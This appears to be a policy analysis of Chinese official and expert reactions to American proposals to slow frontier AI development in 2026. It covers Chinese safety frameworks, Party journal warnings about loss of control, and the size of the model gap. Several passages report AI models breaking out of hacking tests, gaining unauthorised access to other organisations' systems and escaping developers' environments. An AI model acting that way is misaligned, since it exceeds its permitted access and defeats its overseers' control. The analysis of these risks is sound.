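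Qi backed this up with Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, and with an analysis by the bank JPMorgan, which judged that Chinese models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had come close to the American frontier, though the United States still led. Test scores can understate a lead, because two models will score about the same on a test that has become easy for both, but American companies still had plenty of reason to be nervous.

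Ma is plainly right about the limits on China, since Amodei wrote openly that he wanted to widen the American lead. But if holding China back were the whole purpose, Amodei could have asked only for chip controls. Slowing American companies as well makes the lead smaller than chip controls alone would leave it, and Ma's theory doesn't explain why a worried leader would volunteer for that.

The theory may better explain competition among American companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the American AI race and preparing to go public. A common speed limit could help protect that position. However, Sam Altman and Elon Musk also supported the proposal, and their companies had less reason to preserve the existing ranking. Perhaps they hoped for time to catch up, shared Amodei's worry, or thought that agreeing in public would not hurt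 them.

Ma's prediction that everyone will keep racing is also a decent argument for the rules Amodei wants. AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma of their own, which is roughly why Amodei asked for evaluators and government support. The prediction should also hold for Chinese companies, so they would slow down only if Beijing made them.

Xiang Ligang, another telecoms commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei was contradicting himself by seeking China's cooperation while trying to restrict its chips, computing power and models. Governments often pressure a rival while negotiating with it, so the two aims are compatible, but the controls do weaken the offer. The longer Beijing waited to sign, the further behind they would push it, and an agreement to slow down together would then keep it there. Beijing might therefore hurry to sign, but it might equally decide to build its own chips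 first.

Two others focused on Anthropic's business. Xiao Qian, vice-dean of an institute for international AI governance at Tsinghua University, said that cheap, open Chinese models were putting pressure on Anthropic, and that restricting Chinese access to American technology would protect the company. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, thought that AI companies gained from making their products sound dangerous. He said that a company people regard as "strategic infrastructure" has more political influence and a higher valuation.

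Many Americans say the same. The newspaper quoted the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of wanting to concentrate technological and economic power in Anthropic. Karpf also thought the AI industry should not police itself, though he agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse.

The dangers may still be real, and the *Global Times* did not dismiss them. In the article that reported Guo's complaint about fear-mongering, Chen also described four incidents in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. She reported, too, that OpenAI had judged its GPT-6 Astra model to have reached a critical level of hacking ability. She wrote that these disclosures suggested advanced systems were beginning to exceed the limits their developers had intended. Liu also said that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

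Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, came closest to discussing what China might gain. He told Chen that American politicians feared China would catch up faster if the United States slowed down. He called this a narrow way of looking at AI development but did not say they were wrong. His main demand was that AI governance should not become a way to "lock in existing technological advantages". This is a reason to oppose a mutual slowdown in which both countries halve their speed and China stays second, but not to oppose the United States slowing down alone.

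### What the companies did next

On 30 November Amodei and Altman each published another essay saying that his company had slowed some of its internal work.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) ruled out stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he said, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He restated the third step of his plan, which was to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The Chinese objections had therefore not changed his position on chip exports. He also praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

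Most of the new essay concerns American law. Amodei suggested that Congress require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit outside evaluators. He also wanted speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace frontier development more broadly. Faisal reports that Amodei proposed making companies wait 60 to 90 days before deploying new capabilities, and creating an American safety body with the power to block unsafe jumps. Such a law would be a unilateral slowdown, since Congress could pass it without Beijing's agreement, and the chip controls would stay in place.

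Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. According to Faisal, the company wanted the time to protect the model's weights (the internal numbers it learns) from theft, clean up training data and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Altman wrote that OpenAI had slowed down "at a real competitive cost" and argued for more coordination among the leading laboratories.

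This is weak evidence against Ma's prediction that no company would slow down. The companies were describing their own conduct, and a careful company might have fixed 18,000 security problems without any view on how fast frontier AI should advance. Starting one model late is also much less than a halt. Even if every American laboratory had stopped all work for six weeks, China would have gained six weeks at most.

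The *Global Times* had raised a related objection in September. Its *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) observed that the companies calling for a slowdown were still moving faster on computing power, new models, preparations to sell shares, and efforts to shape the rules. Their pace on new models is a fair test of whether they meant what they said. Their growth in computing power is weaker evidence, because a company can buy more chips to serve customers while training models more slowly.

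### Three advisers in Hong Kong

Two days after the new essays appeared, three prominent Chinese AI experts discussed them at a forum in Hong Kong organised by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore. The *South China Morning Post* covered the discussion on 3 December, and other outlets based their stories on its report.

Gao Wen directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy. He said that "development is paramount" and argued that regulators should focus on making AI trustworthy and should not hold back progress over one worry or another. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

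That exception could be quite large. Much of the discussion concerned recursive self-improvement, and the panellists agreed that the industry was already dealing with it. An AI that designs its own successor could change what the successor aims for, so it might well fall under Gao's restrictions. Amodei's proposed speed limit is meant for the same kind of system. They disagree about whether to slow all frontier AI development, but they might agree on a fairly strict rule for AI that builds AI.

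Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, objected to powerful people with vested interests setting the pace of AI development. He wanted evidence and market forces to set it instead. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation, and said AI was an engineering system built by people, not an uncontrollable force of nature. He also called for companies to be legally required to report incidents.

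The two parts of Gong's first principle could conflict. Evidence might show that laboratories should slow down, but market forces would usually push them to hurry, which is why Amodei wants limits. The aviation comparison is also less favourable to fast development than it sounds. Regulators do not let an airliner carry passengers until it has passed its tests, and they can ground every aircraft of a type after a crash. Treating frontier models the same way could sometimes delay them for months. Incident reports make flying safer because the industry survives each crash and learns from it. They would help much less if the first serious AI accident were irreversible.

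Xue Lan, who chaired the session and is dean of the Tsinghua institute where Xiao Qian is vice-dean, was more cautious. He warned that the companies building the leading models might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set for it. This is a serious problem for Gao's approach, because a regulator cannot restrict only the systems that go beyond their design if no one can tell beforehand which ones will. The regulator would need to leave a margin for error, either by testing every powerful model or by limiting each new one to a small improvement over the last. The second option is close to a slowdown, although the reports do not say that Xue drew this conclusion.

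| | Gao Wen | Gong Ke | Xue Lan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Broad rules could hold back development | Executives with vested interests could set the pace | Companies may not foresee when a model will exceed its limits |
| What should happen | Restrict systems that exceed their design or change their own goals | Let evidence and markets decide, with strict safety rules and incident reports | No remedy reported |

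The newspapers made the panel sound more official and more united than it was. Kanchwala's headline calls the speakers "Chinese Leaders", but they were advisers and academics. People in government probably hear Gao's views because he sits on the advisory committee, but they don't necessarily share them. International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) describes Chinese researchers as wanting targeted safeguards instead of a slowdown, which fits Gao well but Xue less so.

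Xinhua does not seem to have wanted to present the event as a national rebuke. Its report, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢, 2026), quoted university leaders and Hong Kong's justice secretary on trustworthy AI and legal frameworks, and did not mention the dispute about slowing down. The report was short and covered the whole forum, so the omission may mean nothing. But if there had been an official campaign against the American proposals, Xinhua could have quoted the line "Development is paramount".

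The panellists also saw room for China and the United States to cooperate on safety. Gong wanted the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which ones they must report to each other, so that the notification system they announced in September could start to work. Gao argued for cooperation because it would speed up AI progress, while conflict would hurt both countries.

### What the replies reject

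Chinese speakers could object to at least three things about the American proposals: slower development, American motives, and restrictions on China. The table sorts their reported remarks.

| Speaker | Slower development | American motives or terms | Restrictions on China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo Jiakun, foreign ministry | No clear position | Warns against fear-mongering and confrontation | No direct comment |
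| Commerce ministry (perhaps not about the essay) | No comment | Accuses Washington of seeking hegemony | Denies that Chinese companies distilled American models on an industrial scale |
| Xiang Ligang, commentator | No clear position | Calls the proposal hostile and contradictory | Objects |
| Xiao Qian, Tsinghua University | No comment | Sees commercial motives | Sees them as protection for Anthropic |
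| Xin Qiang, Fudan University | No clear position | Opposes rules that lock in an advantage | Objects to constraining other countries |
| Ma Jihua, industry analyst | Doubts that any company will do it | Sees an attempt to hold off competitors | Says they will not stop China |
| Gao Wen, government adviser | Opposes broad limits, accepts narrow ones | No comment | No comment |
| Gong Ke, institute director | Wants evidence and markets to decide | Distrusts powerful people with vested interests | No comment |

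In September the objections were overwhelmingly to American motives and to the restrictions. Prominent Chinese experts did not argue at any length against slowing down as such until December, and then they were talking mostly about China. Kanchwala summarises their view as that China should not slow its own industry without good reason. This is evidence that influential people would advise Beijing not to slow down in return. It is also some evidence against a broad mutual slowdown, though Gao's exception leaves room for an agreement about self-improving systems. The panellists did not discuss whether a unilateral American slowdown would benefit China.

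Beijing's view of slowing down would be clearer if an American proposed it without chip controls. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause was fairly close to such a proposal, since its purpose was not to preserve an American lead. Over the next few months the CAC relaxed its draft rules for chatbots. This is only indirect evidence that Beijing had little interest in slowing down, because the agency was responding to companies and other ministries, not to the letter. Chinese companies were also well behind and had just begun to present their own chatbots, so it was a bad moment to ask them to stop. Amodei himself now says that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

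### Why silence proves little

No Chinese official is known to have welcomed an American slowdown, offered to match one, or asked the Americans to keep going. If Beijing secretly hoped for a slowdown, it would have reasons not to say so. Public support from Beijing would help the slowdown's American opponents, lead reporters to ask whether China would slow down too, and sound like an admission that China needed the help. But a government that saw no benefit in a slowdown would have no reason to welcome one either.

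If no Chinese official welcomes an American slowdown, an observer learns little about whether Beijing hopes for one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that it does. He expects officials to avoid welcoming a slowdown 90 per cent of the time if Beijing hopes for one, and 95 per cent of the time if it does not. When no official welcomes it, his estimate falls to about 49 per cent.

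Chinese officials did not promise to slow down too, and that omission is a little more informative. Scott Bessent and Mike Johnson opposed a slowdown, arguing that China would not stop, and Amodei told CBS News that this possibility was the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal, Qi reports. If Beijing had been eager for the Americans to slow down, a spokesman could have weakened the main American objection by saying, even vaguely, that China would consider doing the same. This would have committed China to very little. Guo was asked about the essay two days after it appeared and said nothing of the kind. Perhaps Beijing did not want a slowdown enough to try, or expected Washington not to believe it, or was saving any offer for the meeting between Xi and Trump.

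## Official Chinese warnings about losing control of AI

If Chinese leaders came to share American fears that AI might escape human control, they would have their own reason to want slower development, even if they still distrusted American motives. An agreed slowdown would then look less like a trap. Official Chinese writing about this danger has become much blunter since 2024, and especially since July 2026. But officials still differ over how seriously to take it, and those who describe it most vividly recommend better governance rather than slower development.

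### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework covers many dangers that the binding chatbot rules leave out, and companies follow it voluntarily. A national cybersecurity standards committee drafts it under the CAC's guidance and has published a new version every September since 2024.

The 2024 version lists among its ethical risks that a future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take power from people. It separately warns that AI could help people without expert training design nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. To reduce the weapons risk, it advises developers to keep sensitive weapons data out of training, remove functions that people might abuse, and trace how customers use the system, but it offers much less advice on loss of control.

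The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in 2025, includes preventing loss of control among its guiding principles and says that such a loss could threaten human survival and development. It also explains more clearly than the first version how weapons knowledge could spread. A model picks up basic biology and chemistry from its training text, and tools that look up documents can then fill in the gaps. The framework calls for developers and users to grade systems by risk, leave the final decision to people at critical points, and have a way to cut a system off in an emergency.

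The committee released the third version on 14 September 2026, the same day that the foreign ministry answered the question about Amodei's essay. According to 网信中国's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the announcement on the CAC's WeChat account, the drafters updated the risk categories and adjusted the countermeasures. 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an explainer from the state broadcaster's news service, says that companies should now build safety into every stage of a product's life, from design to retirement, and be able to detect, locate and deal with problems. Their safeguards should match the level of risk.

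Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the framework, told the broadcaster that it combined companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. This is a little closer to the independent evaluation Amodei wants, though Li did not mention giving outsiders the same access as employees. Wang Zhiwei of a CAC technical centre admitted that China still lacked regular expert testing for poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components, and weak guardrails.

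| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, as officials presented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future ethical risk | A guiding principle, linked to human survival | "Safe and controllable" as a guiding principle |
| Biological misuse | AI could help non-experts make weapons | Training text and search tools could spread weapons knowledge | Not mentioned |
| Main requests to developers | Exclude weapons data, limit functions, trace use | Grade risks, keep people in charge, be able to cut a system off | Build safety into every stage, assess it, accept outside checks |

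Neither announcement of the 2026 version mentions biological weapons or an AI that escapes its developers. Both are short and meant for the general public, so the omission is poor evidence that the drafters dropped these subjects. The three versions show a clearer shift from listing dangers to describing procedures. A regulator that has graded systems by risk could hold back only the most dangerous ones, roughly as Gao Wen suggested in Hong Kong. So far officials have presented the grades as a way to decide how much protection a system needs, and have not said that any grade would be too dangerous to build.

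### Two officials, two lists

In September 2026 two senior officials listed the main risks of AI. Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, did so at a press conference on 1 September, reported in 央视新闻's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, did so in an essay published in the magazine *China Cyberspace* (中国网信) on 13 September. The financial website 金融界 reposted a long summary of the essay, *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). The table lists the risks in the order each official gave them.

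| | Wang Lihong, CAC | Chen Yixin, Ministry of State Security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unreliable systems that people cannot fully explain | Threats to political security |
| 2 | Leaps in capability, including "extreme loss of control" | More powerful cyberattacks |
| 3 | AI agents with too much access to users' computers | Spying and leaks |
| 4 | Misuse, including in biology, and lost jobs | Foreign countries' monopoly of technology |
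| 5 | "Technological hegemony" | Strain on law and social order |
| 6 | | AI in war |

Wang based the warning about loss of control on recent incidents in which technology giants' models had broken out of safety tests and attacked other organisations' systems. Wang treated biology as a misuse risk and raised a fairly mild concern, that AI makes it easier to start work in biology and genetics, so someone might break the rules of research ethics. The 2024 framework, by contrast, had discussed weapons.

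Chen's essay, by contrast, began with political security. He wrote that hostile forces use faked video, AI-written articles and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict cheaply and in bulk, which he saw as a direct threat to China's political system and official ideology. To show the scale of the problem, he wrote that AI products had more than 500 million Chinese users by June 2026 and that models were processing over 140 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) a day.

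Chen said Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber marked a new stage in cyberattacks, in which software finds flaws in bulk and links them into complete attacks. His concerns about spying included foreign intelligence services, Chinese users who type sensitive information into foreign chatbots, and "Lobster", a popular open-source agent that outsiders could take over. He accused unnamed countries of using export restrictions to hold others back. He also thought laws were failing to keep up with AI, and that the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel had shown AI moving from a supporting role in war to a central one.

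Nearly all six risks involve a person or a government using AI against China, and none is an AI pursuing its own goals. The order of Chen's list reveals less than the headlines suggested, because Chinese national security doctrine always treats political security as the foundation of the rest, and protecting it is his ministry's job. The omission of loss of control is more interesting, because Wang had listed it second less than two weeks earlier and the incidents were already public.

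Caixin summarised the aim of Chen's essay as carrying out the Five-Year Plan's national security reforms, improving AI governance faster, and defusing the risks. Chen wrote that China must "seize the initiative" while guarding against the dangers. The reported remedies do not include slowing AI development.

His reasoning would support an American slowdown much better than a Chinese one. Most of the harm he describes comes from foreign models, spies, export controls and armies. Several of his risks would shrink if American companies stopped improving their hacking models, while China would be more exposed to the same attacks if its own companies stopped. He did not draw this conclusion, and he probably did not have Amodei's proposal in mind, since Amodei had published it only a day before.

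### From a tool to a threat to survival

For much of 2026, Party writers argued that AI was only a tool. In June *Red Flag Manuscript* (红旗文稿), a magazine that *Qiushi* also carries on its website, published *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of three essays. In one, Yang Jianlei called the fear that machines would replace people a fog that could lead China into a strategic mistake if it was not cleared away. He argued from Marxist theory that AI is an instrument of production, with no consciousness, values or moral responsibility of its own.

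In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model broke out of a hacking test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Qiushi*'s website responded with Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), which opens by saying that what people had long feared had finally happened. Zhong compared the models to a pupil who climbs out of an examination hall and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers.

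Zhong then explained that the models had no malice and were only trying to complete a task. But a capable system with a single goal and enough tools can take hundreds or thousands of small steps that together lead to an outcome its designers never imagined, even if each thing it says is harmless. Zhong cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of a complete loss of control at 10 to 20 per cent, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks people are projecting their own behaviour onto machines. Zhong found that more and more people regard the risk as real.

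Even so, Zhong wrote that the answer was "by no means" to refuse to develop or use AI. Zhong argued that the world should speed up governance as development continues, and that Europe regulated too strictly for innovation while America cared too little about safety, as the incident had shown. Zhong did ask the world's leading AI companies to conduct research prudently and give their models the necessary guardrails. Companies could do that by testing more carefully or by waiting, and Zhong didn't say which.

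The older view persisted. On 7 September, Gu Yekai (2026) wrote in the *People's Daily*, in *读懂人工智能的“千里马之喻”*, that AI has no consciousness of its own, and that whether it does good or harm depends on who uses it, how and for what. Gu compared ungoverned AI to a fine horse without reins, which could turn wild and escape human control. In this comparison, the danger comes from a careless rider, and good reins solve the problem.

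### The *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion"

The strongest warning appeared on 16 November, in the 22nd issue of *Qiushi* for 2026. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026) says that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even create major risks that "threaten human survival".

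Qing Yuan attributed the danger partly to AI's own goals, whereas Gu had attributed it to AI's users. Qing Yuan also wrote that advanced agents already show signs of continuing to evolve on their own, and that their future abilities are hard to predict with traditional assessment methods. Xue Lan made much the same point about companies in Hong Kong two weeks later.

The Chinese term is *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发). *Zhineng* means intelligence, and *baofa* is used for volcanic eruptions, epidemics and sudden booms, while the usual word for a bomb exploding is *baozha*. In English, an "intelligence explosion" means runaway recursive self-improvement. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post that collects reactions to the article, notes that some Chinese readers prefer the looser translation "intelligence burst", which could just mean the present rapid progress.

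The technical meaning fits the rest of the sentence well, which is about AI developing goals of its own, and the remark about self-evolving agents supports it. But the article never explains the term, so this reading is uncertain. The looser translation does not make the warning much milder, because if Qing Yuan only meant the present boom, the warning is that the process that could threaten human survival has already begun.

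The warning is one sentence in a long article about international cooperation. It ends a paragraph on cross-border risks, after faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan gives more space to the gap between rich and poor countries, citing World Bank figures that a few developed countries have 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of venture capital in the industry. Another long passage covers the weaknesses of international governance, including the "small circles" of countries that bypass the United Nations and the export controls that break up supply chains.

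Qing Yuan recommends four kinds of action:

1. Governments and companies should develop technology for governing AI, such as tools that trace software flaws and detect fakes, and share it openly.
2. Rules should be flexible. They should leave industry room to experiment, set red lines that no one may cross, and keep AI under human control at all times.
3. Richer countries should help poorer ones with computing power, training and simple applications, and countries should learn from each other's rules.
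4. Governments that distrust each other should begin with less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build up to harder ones.

None of these is a slowdown. Qing Yuan complains that technology keeps advancing faster than governance. Governments could close that gap by speeding up governance or slowing technology, but the article discusses only faster governance. The red lines could in principle stop some kinds of research, but Qing Yuan doesn't say where they lie or who would enforce them.

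The advice to begin with easy subjects also fits poorly with the warning. If frontier models are already slipping out of human control, starting with a joint project on weather forecasts would leave the most dangerous subject until last. Such a slow start may still be realistic, given how little the two governments trust each other.

### How much the *Qiushi* article reveals about Beijing

According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan considers the article's language on existential risk the strongest yet in such an authoritative outlet. The 2025 framework had already connected loss of control with human survival, but its intended readers were engineers and compliance staff. Officials all over China read *Qiushi* to learn how the leadership wants them to think.

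According to jacquesthibs, other readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The byline gives this reading some support. It names no post or institution, and Qing Yuan may be a pen name, so readers cannot tell from the article whether a senior official or a staff writer wrote it.

A Xinhua commentary on Xi's July speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai listed what China wants done about AI risk: laws, technical monitoring, early warnings, emergency response, and firm limits against misuse. Qing Yuan's recommendations repeat this list almost word for word, so they have the leadership's approval. Qing Yuan's most striking sentence, about AI forming its own goals and threatening human survival, has the least visible support from the leadership, because the commentary mentions neither idea.

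Still, the editors of a Party journal must have meant to print a warning about human extinction. The article shows at least that officials may now discuss the idea in public without seeming to repeat American propaganda. That is a real change from June, when Yang was calling such fears a fog. The same words would carry much more weight in a speech by Xi or a State Council document.

Calls for slower development have had a more cautious reception. *Superintelligence development* (China Daily, February 2026) carried an interview with the scientist Zeng Yi under the heading "Better slow than sorry". The newspaper added that his views did not necessarily represent its own. The interviewer was a *People's Daily* commentator, so state media were willing to publish the argument but not to endorse it.

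On 1 December 2026 the *People's Daily* published *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, whose title calls for building a safe and controllable system of AI development more quickly. It describes safety and control as increasingly an important precondition for the "high-quality development" of AI. Chinese officials attach that phrase to almost every economic policy, and the title's call for speed suggests that the newspaper did not have delay in mind, even though a precondition, taken literally, would be a reason to wait when control is in doubt.

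### Control against speed

In the September 2026 newsletter *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, argues that Americans weigh speed against safety, while Beijing weighs it against control.

Concern about control and concern about safety can lead to different decisions. An anonymous foreign chatbot that spreads political jokes harms nobody physically, but Beijing cannot control it. A model that could help design a dangerous virus is a serious safety problem even in a closely supervised state laboratory, where officials might be confident that they control it. Chen's list of risks closely fits Lee's description, as does the filing system, which gives regulators power over chatbots without testing for the most dangerous abilities.

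The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a *New York Times* report by Lily Kuo, describes how Beijing might "pull the plug, impose an internet blackout and haul in those responsible" if an AI went rogue. The scenario is Kuo's, not an official plan, but the Chinese state does have all three powers. An official who expects these powers to stop a dangerous system has less reason to slow AI development in advance.

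The Hugging Face incident shows why this confidence is misplaced, because the models had already escaped from their developer's test environment. Cutting the power in a Chinese data centre would not stop a model that had copied itself to computers abroad. Beijing also cannot switch off a model in California, which fits the Center for American Progress's argument that an American slowdown would make China's leaders safer.

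However, the official texts do not quite describe a choice between control and speed. In his July speech Xi, like the NDRC's spokesman, used the image of a fine horse running both fast and steadily. Two days later an unsigned commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), explained the image: "Stability without speed is stagnation; speed without stability is recklessness." It argued that clear rules make companies more willing to invest and the public more willing to use AI, so good governance leaves more room for innovation.

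Some of this is true, as the growth of Chinese chatbots after the 2023 rules suggests. But it holds only while safety doesn't slow development much. If making AI controllable took an extra year, the leadership would have to choose between safety and speed, and the commentary gives little guidance except that standing still is also a failure. A Party official who wanted to propose a broad slowdown would have to explain why it was not stagnation.

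Lee's distinction is also less clear when the danger is a loss of control. The Chinese term for losing control, *shikong*, can describe a rumour that censors fail to contain or a machine that nobody can stop, and both would alarm the Party. A government that cares about control more than anything else might ignore many dangers that trouble Americans, but it should not ignore the risk of an AI taking control away from everyone if it believes this could happen inside China.

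### What climate change suggests

Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Beijing might come to believe in the danger of losing control of AI, as it came to believe in climate change. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) argues that Chinese leaders now sincerely regard global warming as a serious danger that China should help to stop. His evidence is that they are moving away from coal, which China has in abundance, and cutting emissions from steel, aluminium and cement. They would not need to do either if they only wanted to rely less on imported oil and gas.

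Chinese leaders once treated climate change mostly as somebody else's problem. China helped to found the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, but resisted binding limits in many rounds of negotiations. At the time its power stations often fell 10 to 20 per cent short of peak demand, and the government mainly wanted to find enough energy for the growing economy. Its diplomats argued that rich countries had caused the problem and should pay more to solve it. Some Chinese commentators even described a "low-carbon conspiracy", in which the West was using climate change to hold China back.

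Chan puts the turning point in the mid-2000s. After a four-year study, twelve government agencies reported in 2006 that climate change was already threatening China's ecosystems and food supply, partly through worse droughts. In 2011 the government made clean technology a core part of its Five-Year Plan. Public denial of climate change then faded, and Chan notes that censors may have helped.

He wants AI safety to follow the same path, from a foreign demand to a domestic priority. Until recently, in his view, Chinese policymakers paid more attention to labels and faked videos than to large-scale dangers such as biological attacks and runaway systems. He thinks they can take those dangers more seriously without believing that superintelligence is close.

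Much of the parallel is convincing. Ma Jihua's suspicion that American companies want a slowdown to keep their lead closely resembles the low-carbon conspiracy theory. If Chan is right, foreign pressure will achieve less than a large Chinese study of what an AI accident would do to Chinese hospitals, banks and power grids. Such a study would also be better evidence of official concern than another article in *Qiushi*. Another sign would be if the *Global Times* stopped printing claims that American safety warnings are a trick.

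The history gives less reason to hope that Beijing will accept limits soon. In 2007, a year after the climate assessment, President Hu Jintao still said that developed countries should cut emissions first and that developing countries had to prioritize growth. Chinese leaders had learned that the danger was real but still wanted others to bear the burden. If they follow the same pattern with AI, they might come to fear losing control but conclude that the country with the most advanced models should be the one to slow down.

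China could also cut emissions without giving up economic growth, by building solar panels, batteries and electric cars. These reduced its dependence on imported fuel and created industries that now lead the world. No obvious product could similarly replace a dangerous frontier model and do the same work. Qing Yuan's call to develop tools for testing and monitoring AI resembles China's climate policy, since Chinese companies could sell them, but the tools would make fast development safer without slowing it down.

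Loss of control also differs from climate change in where it comes from and how quickly it arrives. China is the largest emitter of carbon, so no one could solve the climate problem without it, and the damage appeared in Chinese fields over many years. The most advanced AI models are American, and so were the best-known incidents of 2026, so an official can still tell himself that loss of control happens to careless foreigners. Twelve agencies had time to spend four years on their climate assessment because droughts worsen gradually. If AI research speeds up as Amodei expects, a four-year study of AI could finish long after the decisions it was meant to inform.

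## What China does with chips, money and exports

Kyle Chan believed that Beijing was sincere about climate change because China was making sacrifices to move away from coal. What China does with chips, money and exports can be used to test its sincerity about AI in a similar way. These actions also help show how much China would gain if the West slowed down alone, which depends on how far behind China is and how much of its progress comes from following the Americans.

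### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates published in 2026 of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones range from about two months to nine. Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, put the gap at two to three months in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). DeepSeek's technical paper put its V4 model three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested V4 Pro in April and judged it about eight months behind. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*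 (Ahmed, 2026) warned that the gap could reach nine months.

The gap looks much smaller in percentages. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent in March 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, put it at 15 per cent early in the year, 9 per cent in May and about 3 per cent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The two must be measuring different things, since Bloomberg's figures were far higher than Stanford's in the spring.

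In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched or nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on some tests and was far behind on others, which helps explain the confusion.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
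| Rewriting programs in another language, not public (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32%, estimated from a sample |

CAISI combined the tests using a method that psychologists developed for examinations. The method assumes that a model with ability θ has a 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)) chance of solving a task with difficulty δ, and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about twelve and a half times as high. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time, a gap of 43 percentage points. If DeepSeek solves an easier task 95 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it more than 99 per cent of the time, so the same difference in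 ability produces a gap of less than five points.

The measured gap between Chinese and American models also depends on who chooses the tests. V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek reported, but on CAISI's tests it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. A developer can tune a model for well-known tests, and published questions can end up in training data, so results on unpublished tests deserve more trust. CAISI is part of a government competing with China, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results.

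Even people who agree on the tests can disagree about how many months the gap is, because companies release models in jumps. A new Chinese model usually scores between two American ones, so the gap is longer when counted from the release of the weaker American model than from the stronger one. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to draw a smooth line through each country's releases and measure the distance between the lines, as CAISI does.

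The gap may have been narrower in 2026 than in earlier years. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this is roughly another estimate of the American lead. A lead of four to eight months therefore seems a reasonable estimate for released models, with the higher figures applying to harder and less familiar work. The lead in unreleased models could be longer. For example, the stronger OpenAI model that helped to break into Hugging Face in July was not yet on sale.

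A slowdown would be safer for the United States with a lead of eight months than with the six months assumed earlier. After a year at half speed, American developers would still be two months ahead, even if their Chinese rivals had copied nothing.

### Compute and money

China is much further behind the United States in computing power than in AI models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute installed since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself.

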